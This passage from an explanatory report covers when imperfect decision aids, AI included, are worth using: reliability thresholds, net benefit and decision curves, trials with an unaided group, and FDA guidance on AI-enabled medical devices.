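If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as the time spent consulting the aid, the reliability threshold r* is 80%. An aid that is 78% reliable would make this person more accurate, but not by enough to justify the time.

A user who knows which cases are hard has a different threshold for each kind of case. Suppose they are right on 90% of the easy half and 60% of the hard half, and the effort of consulting the aid offsets five percentage points of accuracy. The aid then has to be 95% reliable to be worth using on easy cases but only 65% reliable on hard ones. If a 70% reliable aid presents its advice on every case, the effort of reading it exactly cancels the benefit. If the user can ask for advice only on hard cases, there is a net benefit. This is a good reason to let people request advice, although it depends on their knowing when they need it.

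To estimate the burden of consulting an aid, Vickers and colleagues ask how many tests a doctor would be willing to do to find one true case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30 magnetic resonance scans for one high-grade cancer, the burden of each scan is a thirtieth of the benefit of finding one such cancer. The same question could be asked about minutes of a radiologist's time.

### How people use the seventy percent figure

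*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* recommends its aid for air traffic control provided that the aid's reliability is "above the threshold of assistance". The recommendation does not give a number for this threshold. The experiment is better evidence for the aid than a threshold could be, because participants also worked without the aid and did worse.

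Other researchers use the figure to choose which accuracy levels to test in an experiment, as in the study that lowered an AI's accuracy to 60%. This is sensible as long as the experiment also has an unaided group.

The reliability threshold is least suitable as a pass mark. Whether an aid passes can depend on which correct rejections the evaluators count, as with the FAA's Conflict Probe. A pass mark also does not account for the costs of errors or the accuracy of the users.

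There is still a reasonable case for some lower limit. Wickens and Colcombe warn that below the threshold, people "may continue to depend on the imperfect diagnostic automation". If so, designers can't rely on users to reject a bad aid. Jones and colleagues' experiments support this concern, since people without feedback did not discount a chatbot that was always wrong.

A rough rule is also useful when no local data exist, such as when a team has to decide which early prototypes deserve more work before it has users to test. Higher reliability was associated with greater benefit in both regressions, despite their statistical weaknesses, and none of the FAA's 34 comparisons showed a loss with an aid that was more than 80% reliable. It is therefore fair to be suspicious of a 60% reliable alarm for people with several tasks, and to ask its designers for stronger evidence.

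That argument supports using the figure to decide what to test, but not to approve or reject an aid. In Rieger and colleagues' study, novices became less accurate with an aid that was 85% reliable. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, however, family doctors included the right diagnosis in their lists more often when they had an AI that was right 62% of the time.

A team with no data on its aid can usually still find out how accurate the intended users are. Requiring the aid to be more accurate than its users is a better starting point than requiring 70% accuracy. This rule is cautious if people accept good advice more readily than bad, as they did on average in Berger and colleagues' data, but too lenient if they don't, which seems to have been true of the hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. The rule also assumes that misses and false alarms are equally harmful.

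### Net benefit and trials with an unaided group

Vickers and colleagues argue that measures such as hit rate and false alarm rate can't show by themselves whether doctors should use a test, because nobody can say how good those numbers have to be. They recommend net benefit, which puts hits and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = (hits ÷ N) − (false alarms ÷ N) × pt ÷ (1 − pt)

N is the number of cases, and pt is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which the doctor would act. It equals C ÷ (C + M), so the last factor is simply C ÷ M. For the 100 men in the prostate example, the results are:

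| Most biopsies the doctor would do to find one cancer | Threshold probability | Net benefit of biopsying everyone | Net benefit of using the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 6.3% | 9.5% |

A net benefit of 16.4% is worth as much as finding 164 cancers per 1,000 men with no needless biopsies. If using the marker also required a scan, the doctor would subtract the scan's burden, about 3.3 percentage points in the earlier example. Biopsying everyone would then be slightly better than using the marker, even at a 20% threshold.

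A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so doctors only have to agree on a plausible range for the cost ratio. In the prostate example, a urologist says that nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and that few patients would refuse one at a risk above 20%. The marker is the better choice only at thresholds above about 11%, so whether it helps depends on the patient's preferences.

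Net benefit normally describes what would happen if doctors and patients always acted on the test result. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that this does not always happen in practice, since an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. They suggest adding impact studies, which measure how a test changes decisions and patients' outcomes.

Evaluators of a decision aid can calculate net benefit from people's final decisions. In the 1,000-case example with M = 9C, net benefit rises from 5.5% without the aid to 7.0% with it, even though accuracy falls. This gain is equivalent to catching 15 more events with no extra false alarms.

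Getting these figures requires a trial in which some people work without the aid, or the same people work both with and without it. The trial should use the aid's natural errors, a realistic base rate and the other tasks users will have to do at the same time. The benefit estimated earlier from Berger and colleagues' acceptance rates was a rise in accuracy from 75% to 78.8%. A trial would need about 1,900 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. Fewer could be enough if the same people judged the same cases with and without the aid.

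### What the US medical device regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has moved towards asking about joint performance. In its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the agency asks manufacturers to choose success criteria before a study begins and to justify them clinically. It does not set a general minimum accuracy.

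For some devices, the agency suggests asking whether the intended user does at least as well with the device as alone or with another device. It notes that manufacturers of aids for reading medical images usually answer this with reader studies, which compare users' performance with and without the aid. It also recommends separate results for users of different skill where relevant, which matters because an aid that helps novices may not help experts.

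An aid exactly at its break-even point would pass the "as well or better" test, which can be reasonable if the aid saves time. The draft also suggests that, after a device goes on sale, manufacturers monitor changes in disease prevalence and user behavior. Either change could move an aid across its break-even point.

The guidance is not binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026 and that the FDA had made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months.

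In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the agency says a device could be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician. The agency adds that it may be right to assess the clinician and device together, depending on how people will use the device.

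A device that only matches the median clinician could make better clinicians worse if they follow it too readily, so a comparison that tests clinician and device together is more informative for a decision aid. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect.

Guidance from January 2026 allows companies to sell more decision support software without FDA review before sale, according to *FDA loosens the reins*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, explains that having a healthcare provider in the loop can be one of the conditions for lighter regulation, but that the software must not analyse medical images. A provider in the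 loop is only a partial safeguard, since clinicians in several experiments followed an AI's wrong advice. Hospitals that buy software the FDA has not reviewed will have to ask the seller for a comparison with unaided clinicians, or run one themselves.
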